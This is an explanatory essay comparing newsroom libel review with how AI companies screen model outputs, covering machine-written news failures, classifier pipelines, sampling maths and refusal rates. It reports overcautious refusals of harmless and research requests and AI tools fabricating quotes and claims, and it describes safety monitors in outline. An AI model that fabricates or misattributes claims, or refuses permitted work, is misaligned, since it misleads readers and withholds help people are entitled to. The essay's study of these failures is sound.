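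Lawyers don't entirely agree on what a review should achieve. Tofel says the main aim is to prevent lawsuits, since even winning one is expensive. McCraw says in Harvard Gazette's *Defending The Times in a perilous age* that the newspaper can't stop people from suing but would like to keep them from having "great claims".

Some evidence supports McCraw's version. In *Dresbach v. Doubleday* (1981), a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled for a book publisher without a full trial. The Media Law Resource Center (2012) notes that the publisher had independently substantiated everything that might be libellous, gone through the author's sources and checked public records. This shows that careful checking can help in court, but it is only one case, and the publisher did far more than an ordinary legal read involves.

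The Times's record is also suggestive evidence that review works. Before the Spears verdict, the newspaper said it had not lost an American libel case over one of its articles in more than 50 years. But the actual malice rule protected it in many of those cases, and it also had experienced reporters and the money to fight. McCraw also says that most Times stories need little or no legal work, and that for some years the paper faced only a couple of libel suits a year. Most stories would therefore probably not lead to a lawsuit even if no lawyer read them.

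Legal review probably makes some stories easier to defend, especially when the lawyer finds an accusation that the documents don't support. How many lawsuits it prevents and whether it is worth the cost are still matters of professional judgement.

### The cost of caution

A review can also remove something that the publisher could safely have said. In November 2025, the BBC cut a line calling Donald Trump "the most openly corrupt president in American history" from a talk by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman in the Reith Lectures, its best-known annual lecture series. Breese (2026), in *The Stories that don't get written*, reports that the BBC had commissioned the lecture, put it through editorial review and recorded it in front of 500 people. It removed the line four weeks later, on legal advice. At the time, Trump was threatening to sue the BBC over a different programme.

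The BBC answered that it was "standard practice" for programmes to reflect the legal advice they receive. It also stopped its journalists from repeating the line in their coverage of the dispute, and a presenter on Radio 4's *The Media Show* told listeners she could not say what it was. Bregman said his lecture was about exactly this kind of self-censorship by institutions afraid of the powerful.

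"Most openly corrupt" is partly an opinion, but a court might decide that "corrupt" implied specific criminal acts, which the BBC would then have to prove. Breese says the BBC cut the line because defending it would have been too expensive, not because it was wrong. This is Breese's interpretation, since the BBC's public answer mentions only the legal advice. Breese also works for Tokio Marine HCC, which sells insurance against such claims, and argues that insurance helps difficult stories get published.

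The BBC's answer also shows how advice can become a decision, because if programmes routinely follow legal advice, the lawyer in effect decides what to broadcast. An editor is free to overrule the lawyer, but will have trouble explaining that choice if someone sues.

The Reith case became public because Bregman complained, but often nobody outside the newsroom knows what was cut. Researchers call this loss the chilling effect of libel law. *Libel and the Media* (Barendt et al., 1997), which draws on interviews with people across the British media, distinguishes two forms of it. The direct effect occurs when a lawyer or editor changes or removes a passage. The structural effect occurs earlier, when journalists avoid a subject or a person altogether because they expect legal trouble, so a record of lawyers' edits would show only the direct effect.

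Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon looked for a chilling effect in *Defamation Law's Chilling Effect* (2004) by comparing more than 1,400 newspaper articles from Australia, where libel law was stricter, and the United States. The American articles made defamatory allegations about politicians and companies more often. A chilling effect would produce this difference, but the two countries' newspapers also differ in other ways.

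Breese cites a UNESCO finding that self-censorship among journalists rose by 63% between 2022 and 2025. That figure is harder to connect to libel law, because journalists also censor themselves out of fear of violence, arrest or losing their jobs.

Libel law is meant to discourage false accusations, so some of what it suppresses is no loss. To measure the harm, a researcher would have to know how many of the suppressed allegations were true, and comparing published articles cannot show that.

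## What happened when news organisations published machine-written text?

News organisations have published machine-written text for more than a decade, often after some form of editorial check. Nobody has run a controlled trial of newsroom review on such text, so these organisations' experiences are the closest substitute. They are hard to compare because each organisation counted errors differently, and failures attract more press coverage than successes.

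### Checking the template

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014. Its reporters had been writing about 300 a quarter. AP announced that software could produce up to 4,400 reports of 150 to 300 words each in roughly the same time. By the following year, AP was producing more than 3,000 a quarter.

Roush (2015), in *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*, quotes a description of the process. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research take the figures AP wants from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases, and put them into a data feed. The program Wordsmith then turns the figures into sentences, following rules that AP's editors helped to set. According to Nieman Lab, the stories go out on AP's wires without human intervention, though journalists watch for errors and correct them.

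Instead of reading each story, the editors check the template, which consists of fixed text, gaps for the data and rules for choosing between phrases. An invented template might contain this sentence:

*(Company) said its quarterly profit (rose/fell) to (amount).*

An editor can test the template with one company whose profit rose and another whose profit fell, then with the awkward cases. If profit stayed the same, neither "rose" nor "fell" works. If the company lost money, the template needs a different sentence. Once the editor has added these versions, the wording will be right for every company whose data are right.

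This saves more work as the stories get longer. Suppose a story has ten sentences and each comes in three versions. The software can then produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different stories, even before the figures vary, but the editors have to approve only 30 sentences and any combinations that might clash. A story can't accuse anyone of fraud unless one of those sentences does.

Templates still fail if the data are wrong or if something happens that the editors didn't foresee. If a company splits each of its shares into seven, the price of one share drops to about a seventh, although the shareholders have lost nothing. A template with no rule for share splits would report this as a crash. It would make the same mistake for every company that split its shares, but an editor could fix all of these errors by adding one rule.

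Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge, said in an interview carried by Talking Biz News that testing had exposed "a fair number of errors". AP worked with its two suppliers to stop them from recurring. She said mistakes had become rare, but this is AP's own assessment and she gave no error rate. AP later told TVNewsCheck that the remaining work was mostly data maintenance, with spot checks and monitoring, and that reporters still covered about 100 companies thoroughly themselves.

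AP also said that these stories involve no artificial intelligence. A language model has no list of approved sentences, because it writes one word or word fragment at a time. With ten plausible choices for each of 20 words, it could write 10²⁰ different sentences. Editors can approve the prompt (the instructions they give the model), but the prompt doesn't determine what the model will write. A new rule in a template removes an error for good, but a new prompt may only make it less common and may cause other errors.

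### Reading every article

The technology site CNET had people review each article, the more traditional method. It published 77 personal finance explainers written with the help of an AI tool, with titles such as "What Is Compound Interest?". The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and according to Fortune (2023), readers could learn of the tool's involvement only by clicking on that byline.

In January 2023, Futurism revealed that CNET was publishing machine-written articles and then found errors in them, even though CNET's editors had supposedly reviewed them, according to Windows Central's *CNET proves the point*. CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them (53%). Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that the editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said a "small number" needed substantial correction and others had minor faults such as incomplete company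 names or vague language. CNET also edited some of the articles for plagiarism. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* reports that CNET then stopped using the tool, at least temporarily.

These articles should have been fairly easy to review. There were only 77, none was breaking news, and the subject was basic finance. CNET hasn't published a record of the editing, so it is unclear how carefully the editors read them. But this kind of error can be easy to miss in fluent text. A paragraph that confuses the interest on a deposit with the total balance reads well, and an editor will notice the mistake only by doing the calculation.

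The 53% figure shows that the first review missed many errors that the second one found. That doesn't mean the software was worse than CNET's own writers, because publishers rarely audit a whole batch of human-written articles this closely. They usually correct the errors that someone reports to them.

Invented quotes are also hard to catch by reading because they look just like real ones. An editor has to ask for the recording or call the person quoted. In March 2026, Emily Bell wrote in CJR that a European journalist had apologised for using AI to fabricate quotes, including some attributed to her.

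### Summaries of checked articles

A summary should be easier to check than an original article, because the editor can compare it with the text it summarises. Bloomberg News began adding AI-generated summaries to its articles in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen by the end of March, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). In one case, the article correctly said that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs.

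Bloomberg said its subject experts evaluated the summaries to improve the model, according to The Washington Times (2025). Like AP's work on its templates, this is a check on the system, and Bloomberg didn't say in its statement whether anyone approved each summary before it appeared. The Washington Times found that Bloomberg had removed the summaries from at least 20 stories after publication.

The error rate implied by Bloomberg's three dozen corrections depends on how many summaries it published. The rate would be 1% for 3,600 summaries and 0.1% for 36,000, not counting errors that nobody noticed. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards, according to Slashdot's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025).

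Apple's summaries caused a different problem, because the publisher had no chance to check them. In December 2024, iPhone software condensed several BBC news alerts into one notification, which falsely said that the man accused of murdering an American health-insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC's editors could check their own alerts, but Apple's software wrote the summary afterwards, on the reader's phone, and showed it under the BBC's name. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news apps. Newsrooms have a similar problem when an editor adds a headline after the legal read, although a lawyer who is still at work can check that headline.

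### A different script for each listener

The Washington Post released Your Personal Podcast, an AI product, on 10 December 2025. It customises podcasts for individual users (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*). Editors therefore have no single script to approve.

The Post did test the product first. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) describes an internal review in which testers marked each script as a pass (publishable) or a fail (not publishable). In three rounds, between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, so these figures probably overstate the share with serious errors. But even if half of the failures were overcautious, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

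The review also concluded that "small prompt changes" were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The Post's product review team still recommended releasing the podcasts, with a label warning that they could contain errors, and promised to work with the newsroom on the remaining problems.

Semafor's *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reported that staff had found invented and misattributed quotes less than 48 hours after the podcasts launched. Some scripts also presented a source's words as the newspaper's own position. That error would particularly worry a libel lawyer, because it can turn "prosecutors say he took bribes" into "he took bribes". One editor wrote to colleagues that the Post should withdraw the tool immediately.

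The company replied that the product was a beta, or trial version, and that digital products develop this way. It planned to keep publishing the podcasts, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. In May 2026 the Post was still experimenting with them, according to a description of an interview with its technology chief in Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

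The Post's testing revealed a high failure rate before any listener heard a podcast, but the company released the product anyway. Editors can also overrule their lawyers, but a lawyer who objects to a sentence can usually suggest a safer one. The Post's testers could not fix the problem by rewriting a single sentence, and they said adjusting the prompt would not have helped much. The company could accept the errors, rebuild the product or drop it.

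### The Politico arbitration

Politico, an American political news organisation, used AI in two products. Live Summaries covered the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate reports on policy topics from Politico's journalism.

Politico's journalists asked its AI tool, Report-Builder, what the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", two groups that don't exist, were lobbying Congress about. According to Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, the tool generated claims that the basket weavers were worried about data privacy and that the plumbers supported a tax break on tips. An earlier report from the tool described the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as something that might still happen, though it had happened in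 2022. The product team corrected that error.

The journalists' union had filed formal complaints in August 2024, arguing that Politico had broken their contract. The contract required 60 days' notice and negotiation before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect the journalists' jobs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

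At a hearing in July 2025, Politico's managers argued that its editorial standards did not apply to these experiments. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, admitted that he would not publish Report-Builder's error-filled reports as articles. But he said the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and journalists did not review its outputs (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). By this reasoning, a publisher could exempt text from its editorial standards by not having journalists review it.

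The arbitrator in the contract dispute ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. The union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), lists the findings. Politico had posted the live summaries without human editing and left their factual errors uncorrected. Report-Builder had also produced, without editorial review, 500-word reports that carried headlines, cited named journalists' work and contained "glaring errors". The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

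MediaPost's *AI Fail*, a commentary on the hearing, gives a slightly different account. It says the live summaries were under editorial control but changed so quickly that editors could barely keep up. Both accounts could be true if editors were nominally in charge but had no time to read the summaries.

Politico's leaders told staff they respected the decision, according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025). After months of negotiation, the company agreed in 2026 to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports.

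The ruling enforced one contract, so it doesn't oblige other publishers to review or correct AI text. Even for Politico, the union's summary mentions the uncorrected errors as evidence but doesn't describe a separate duty to publish corrections.

### Answers that no editor checks

AI assistants also answer questions about the news, and no newsroom reviews their answers. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published an audit of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

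The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of the answers. In some cases, an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Another article on the audit, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, reports major accuracy errors in 20% of the answers. Since 31% and 20% add up to more than 45%, at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem. When the journalists also counted minor faults, 81% of the answers had at least one problem, according to ASIS International.

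Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The assistants were also improving. In an earlier study, the BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about its own news, and the comparable figure in the new study was 37%.

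The assistants have changed since October 2025, but the EBU was still citing the audit in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Results from newer tests are more mixed. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports on a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

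The test used falsehoods that NewsGuard already knew about. A chatbot may find published evidence against a well-known propaganda story, but probably not against a mistake it has just made about a local councillor. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes another weakness, which is that chatbots can get the facts right but the context wrong, and so make conspiracy theories seem more respectable.

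### Where review held

AP was the only one of these publishers whose editors could inspect the possible wording before release. AP and Bloomberg reported few errors, but each was judging its own work.

| | Could editors approve the possible wording in advance? | Did someone read each text before release? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Yes | No | Mistakes "rare", according to AP |
| CNET | No | Yes, according to CNET | 41 of 77 articles corrected |
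| Bloomberg | No | Not stated | At least three dozen summaries corrected; 99% met its standards, according to Bloomberg |
| Washington Post | No | No, only test scripts | 68% to 84% of test scripts failed |
| Politico's Report-Builder | No | No | "Glaring errors", according to the arbitrator |

AP also had an easier task. Its stories reported a few standard figures, while Report-Builder had to answer whatever a subscriber asked. The AI products used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models might well make fewer errors with the same review.

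Some newsrooms may have reviewed AI text successfully without attracting attention. Tani mentions that Business Insider's AI tool generated a handful of stories, which a person edited, and that the Wall Street Journal used AI to summarise its own articles. He reports no errors but gives no audit results, so these examples are weak evidence that the review worked.

AP and the Post both found errors in testing. AP could trace each error to a rule or a piece of data and change that rule or data, while the Post's testers expected further changes to the prompt to help little. It also mattered who made the decision to release. Patterson, an editor, oversaw AP's project, but product teams led the work at the Post and Politico, and journalists who objected could not stop the release.

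A publisher could keep some of the benefits of AP's method by having a language model choose only from sentences that editors have already approved. Such a tool could not invent a quote, but it could still pick the wrong sentence, and it could not answer most of the questions that Politico's subscribers wanted to ask.

The alternative is to test a random sample of the outputs and agree beforehand on the failure rate that would stop the launch. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of scripts fail, testers would need to read about 300 and find no failures. They would have to repeat the test after any important change to the model or the prompt, and they would learn little about topics missing from the sample.

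European law now gives publishers a reason to prefer human review. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) describes an EU rule, in effect since 2 August 2026, that requires publishers to label AI-generated text published to inform the public unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption does not depend on how many errors the review catches. CNET's articles might have qualified, even though more than half of them later needed correcting.

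## Can newsroom-style selection work on millions of outputs a day?

CNET's editors had only 77 articles to read, while an AI company has to choose among billions of outputs, usually within seconds. AI companies now do this in stages, much as newsrooms do, but software makes nearly all the decisions.

In mid-2025, about 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University. That is about 3.6 messages per user per day. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than 1 billion users, which at the same rate would mean over 3.6 billion messages a day. The figure may well be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

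### How AI companies screen outputs

Screening begins with the model's training. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI teaches its main reasoning models its written safety policies so that they can work out how a rule applies before they answer. A publisher does something similar when it teaches reporters some libel law. Training reduces the number of bad outputs but does not identify the ones that remain.

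To find the outputs that need closer review, companies run a check that takes little computation on every output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a system for Claude, the company's family of models. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules from which Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers. The check is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers inside the model as it writes. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers.

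The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. A stronger classifier then examines only those, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, an exchange with 0.8 from the probe and 0.2 from the classifier would score 0.53.

This is a form of referral. The probe passes a suspicious exchange on instead of refusing it, so a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't bother the user. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

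The stronger classifier reads the user's request together with the model's answer. This would matter for defamation too, since "Yes, he did" is harmless on its own but not as a reply to someone asking whether a named councillor took bribes. Reading both sides of every conversation raised computing costs by 50% in Anthropic's tests, so the company does it only for flagged exchanges.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, high-recall classifiers pick out content on the subject, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner checks it against a detailed policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released a public version, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's written policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An ordinary classifier learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the policy itself, so changing a rule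 means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a publisher could use its own list of triggers as the policy and revise it the same day.

Other checks run after the user has the answer. OpenAI sometimes uses Safety Reasoner this way to avoid a delay, and can still intervene if it finds something unsafe. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after responding, recording whether it may involve a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should look at it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the model Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The share of harmful conversations it catches may be lower, because the comparison leaves out those that both methods missed.

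A false positive rate of 1% would produce 10 million false alarms in a billion harmless conversations, so people can read only the most urgent cases. Their findings can still affect many later outputs. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, staff who identify a problem can work with the training teams to change how the model learns, or adjust the standing instructions it receives with every request.

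Some harm can't be seen in any single exchange. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests. A reviewer who checked those requests one at a time, as a lawyer reviews articles, could approve them all.

### What the filters cost

Anthropic has published how many harmless requests each generation of its classifiers causes Claude to refuse and how much computing each generation adds.

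| | Harmless requests refused | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| First version (2025) | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Successor (2026) | 0.05% | about 1% |

On a billion harmless requests, the first version of the classifiers would wrongly refuse 3.8 million (0.38%) and its successor 500,000 (0.05%). The older figure is fairly uncertain because it rests on only about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 random conversations that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested. The true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. The newer figure comes from a month of real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four versions of the system and found that the one now in use needed the least compute and was the hardest to defeat.

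OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. The company often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. The larger model scored 82.9% on a set of moderation examples and 79.3% on a set of real chatbot requests. These scores can't be converted into a false positive rate for everyday traffic. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

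None of these figures covers defamation. Anthropic developed its classifiers mainly to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a subject unrelated to most conversations. People's names and accusations against them come up in ordinary questions about news, history and work, so a defamation filter would probably raise more false alarms.

### A billion outputs in two stages

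Suppose a model writes 1 billion outputs a day and 1 in 100,000 contains a harmful false accusation, or 10,000 a day. If the first classifier has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, it flags 9,000 of the bad outputs and about 1 million good ones.

A second classifier then checks everything the first one flagged. It also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it flags 8,100 of the remaining bad outputs and about 10,000 of the good ones.

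| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000 | about 1 billion | 0.001% |
| After the first stage | 9,000 | about 1 million | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 8,100 | about 10,000 | 45% |

The two stages together have 81% recall, so 1,900 bad outputs still reach users. The 18,100 outputs left for review are about 362 times the 50 articles a day that the Guardian's lawyers might receive. The company would need about 940 people working eight-hour days if each output took 25 minutes to review, like the crime report in the earlier example, or 38 people if each took one minute.

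A large AI company could pay 38 people. But they might not reach an output for hours, so the company has to either let the software block all 18,100 outputs, more than half of which are harmless, or release them and have people check them later.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the two classifiers make independent errors. They may not, because an accurate report of a real conviction contains a person's name and a crime, and could wrongly trigger both. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 100,000 good outputs would remain alongside the 8,100 bad ones. The workload would be 2,162 times the Guardian's, and only 7.5% of the flagged outputs would be bad.

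A company can reduce this overlap by using a different method at each stage. Anthropic says its probe and its stronger classifier each catch things the other misses. For accusations, the second stage could search for evidence, which would take too long in the first stage.

### Which newsroom triggers can a machine apply?

The most useful trigger for automated screening is probably an accusation against a named living person. A language model can recognise such accusations in any wording, even without legal terms. It may need to look up whether the person is alive, and it can confuse people who share a name. This trigger protects ordinary people as well as celebrities, which a list of people who sue does not.

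Legal terms such as "bankrupt" and "charged with" are even easier to find, since a simple word list is enough. But the list can't show whether a man was convicted or only charged, so the software would still have to check a court record or a reliable news report.

A machine can also apply the trigger for people who often sue by searching court records for the names in an output, and it could check minor characters too.

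Risky topics are easy to detect but too broad to use alone. Sexual assault is on the Reporters Committee's list, but a user who asks how to support a friend after an assault hasn't accused any identifiable person. A filter that blocked the whole topic would also block help for people who badly need it.

A machine can only partly handle cases where a text identifies someone without naming them. Earlier parts of the conversation may help, for instance if the user has mentioned where "my manager" works. But whether the user can recognise the person depends on what they already know, which the company usually can't tell.

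A model that reads its rules from a written policy is well suited to legal restrictions that change from day to day. The Guardian emails its journalists about active criminal cases, and a company could add the same notices to the policy without retraining the model. The company would also have to know which country the user is in, because a sentence that breaks the law in Britain may be legal in the United States.

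Software could improve most on newsroom practice by comparing claims with their sources. A lawyer compares the important sentences with the documents, while a program could open every page an answer cites and check whether it supports the claim. This check would have flagged many answers in the BBC and EBU's 2025 audit, where 31% had significant sourcing problems. It doesn't help when an answer cites nothing, and it would pass an accurate summary of a false article, just as Rolling Stone's checkers could pass an accurate account of a false story.

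Other newsroom triggers depend on things a machine can't know or do. An editor knows which reporters tend to exaggerate and can ask one of them, "How do you know this?" A model can answer the same question, but its answer is another output and may be just as wrong. The company can measure how often the model makes mistakes on each subject, which is a rough substitute for knowing the reporter.

The company also cannot realistically ask the subject for comment. A response could take days, and the request would reveal what a user had asked in private. It might also spread the accusation, as when a reporter leaves it with a receptionist. The software could instead search for a denial the person has already published and include it in the answer, but most private individuals will never have published one.

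Promises to confidential sources and secret recordings rarely matter here, because a chatbot answering a question has usually done no newsgathering of its own.

### How many outputs must a company sample?

Triggers don't show how many bad outputs get through. To estimate that, a company can check outputs at random.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all outputs is bad. The chance that *n* random outputs are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If a company checks *n* random outputs and finds nothing wrong, it can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

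Testers would need about 300 podcast scripts with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 clean outputs. At one minute per output, 625 people could read that many in a working day.

The sample also has to contain no errors, and even a model with 1 bad output in a million would fail that test about a quarter of the time. After a single error, the company would need a total of about 474,000 outputs, with no further errors, to rule out the same rate. The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss half, it doubles to 6/*n*.

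AI models can do much of this reading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used one to judge how three openly available models responded to 100,000 randomly chosen requests from real chatbot users. The models refused 2.3% to 4.3% of the requests. The sample is more than large enough to measure something this common, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. But if only 1 output in 100,000 were bad, the sample would contain one bad output on average and might contain none.

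Measuring what the first classifier misses is even harder. In the worked example, it misses 1,000 bad outputs among nearly a billion that it doesn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about a million of those to find one. It takes less work to plant bad examples and count how many the classifier catches. With 1,000 planted examples, a company could measure a recall of 90% to within about two percentage points. The result would apply only to errors that resemble the planted ones, but newsrooms know even less about how many risky stories their journalists fail to send to a lawyer.

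The company can review a sample of outputs to measure the risk, see whether its filters work, and tell when a new version of the model has made things worse, but this doesn't protect the person who gets a bad answer.

### Passing one output does not clear the next

A lawyer who approves an article has reviewed what every reader will see. But a model may answer the same question differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. A small change in the question can also change the answer.

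Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. From the same results, the researchers calculated that these five models would, on average, get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time if they tried each of the four questions in a set four times.

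This stricter test turned small differences between models into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

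Models that failed one question did not often fail closely related ones. Among the 12 best models, when a model failed a question in a set, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models rarely failed the other three.

The same pattern would make false accusations hard to find. A tester might ask whether a councillor has ever been charged with a crime and get the right answer. A user might then ask what the councillor was charged with and get an invented offence. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar version of the question.

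These figures aren't error rates for ordinary conversations. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about what a picture showed. On text alone, the nine best models got all 16 answers right for 83% to 97% of the sets. Newer models may well be more consistent about accusations than about everyday objects like coffee mugs, but the researchers didn't test that.

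The results also affect how a company should sample. It learns much less from asking 3,000 questions 100 times each than from asking 300,000 questions from different users, though both produce 300,000 outputs, because the smaller set may not include a harmful wording. Editors need to approve a template only once, but the filter has to check every new output, even for an old question, because an earlier pass proves so little.

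### Wrongful refusals

A refusal can come from a filter that checks the request, from the model itself or from a filter that checks the answer, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% covers only refusals by its classifiers. Claude may also decline harmless requests on its own, so users can see a higher refusal rate than 0.05%.

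Estimates also vary greatly with the choice of requests. The same paper found that models wrongly refused 0.4% to 2.8% of requests in an older test, but 15.2% to 45.2% in a newer one made up of harmless requests that look suspicious. Even counting refusals can be difficult. A simple program that looked for typical opening phrases counted refusals by GPT-5 mini in 32.8% of a mixed set of requests, while a closer reading found 20.9%. The model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway.

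Biology researchers meet far more refusals than most users. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20.0% of legitimate research requests. Three models refused more than half, while DeepSeek R1 refused 0.4%. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not rise with the risk.

Newer models can still refuse trivial tasks. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, safety systems blocked 1.6% of attempts with Claude Opus 5.5, 0.6% with Claude Fable 5.2, and none with the models from Google and OpenAI.

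Anthropic has sometimes over-blocked on purpose. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The company feared the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

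Sending a question to a weaker model does less damage than refusing it. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker model's answers counted, but only 55.56% when the testers marked the diverted questions as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The weaker model therefore answered about 38% of the test's questions correctly.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In its own tests, this reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, so the improvement came from identifying harmless questions more accurately, not simply from raising the threshold. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests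 much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for computer security and accepted that it would block some legitimate work.

A filter for accusations would have a similar drawback. If it blocked every sentence that connected a politician with a crime, voters couldn't ask about a real conviction. The BBC cut one line from one lecture, but this filter would apply the same caution to every conversation.

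### Is more review before release worth the money?

The expected-loss rule that justified a lawyer's read also applies to computing. Suppose each output costs one cent to write, so a billion cost $10 million, and the first classifier flags about 1 million of them. A second check that costs ten cents per flagged output, ten times as much as writing it, would add $100,000, or 1%, to the bill. With the figures from the worked example, the company would catch 8,100 bad outputs for about $12 each.

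If the company spent a dollar on each check and the second stage became perfect, it would catch all 9,000 bad outputs that reach it. That is 900 more than before for an extra $900,000, or $1,000 per additional catch. The second stage still couldn't catch the 1,000 bad outputs that the first one missed, so beyond some point the money is better spent on the first stage.

Whether $1,000 is a good price depends on the harm. It is trivial compared with the damage that could result from helping someone build a biological weapon, which is why Anthropic accepted so many false alarms in biology. It is probably more than the average damage from a false remark about a councillor that only one person reads, although a few such remarks could make somebody lose a job.

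The best argument for checking an accusation before release is that the person accused may never find out about it, and so may never seek a remedy. The user who saw it may also repeat it elsewhere. A better check can also reduce wrongful refusals, so spending more on review need not increase the number of outputs blocked.

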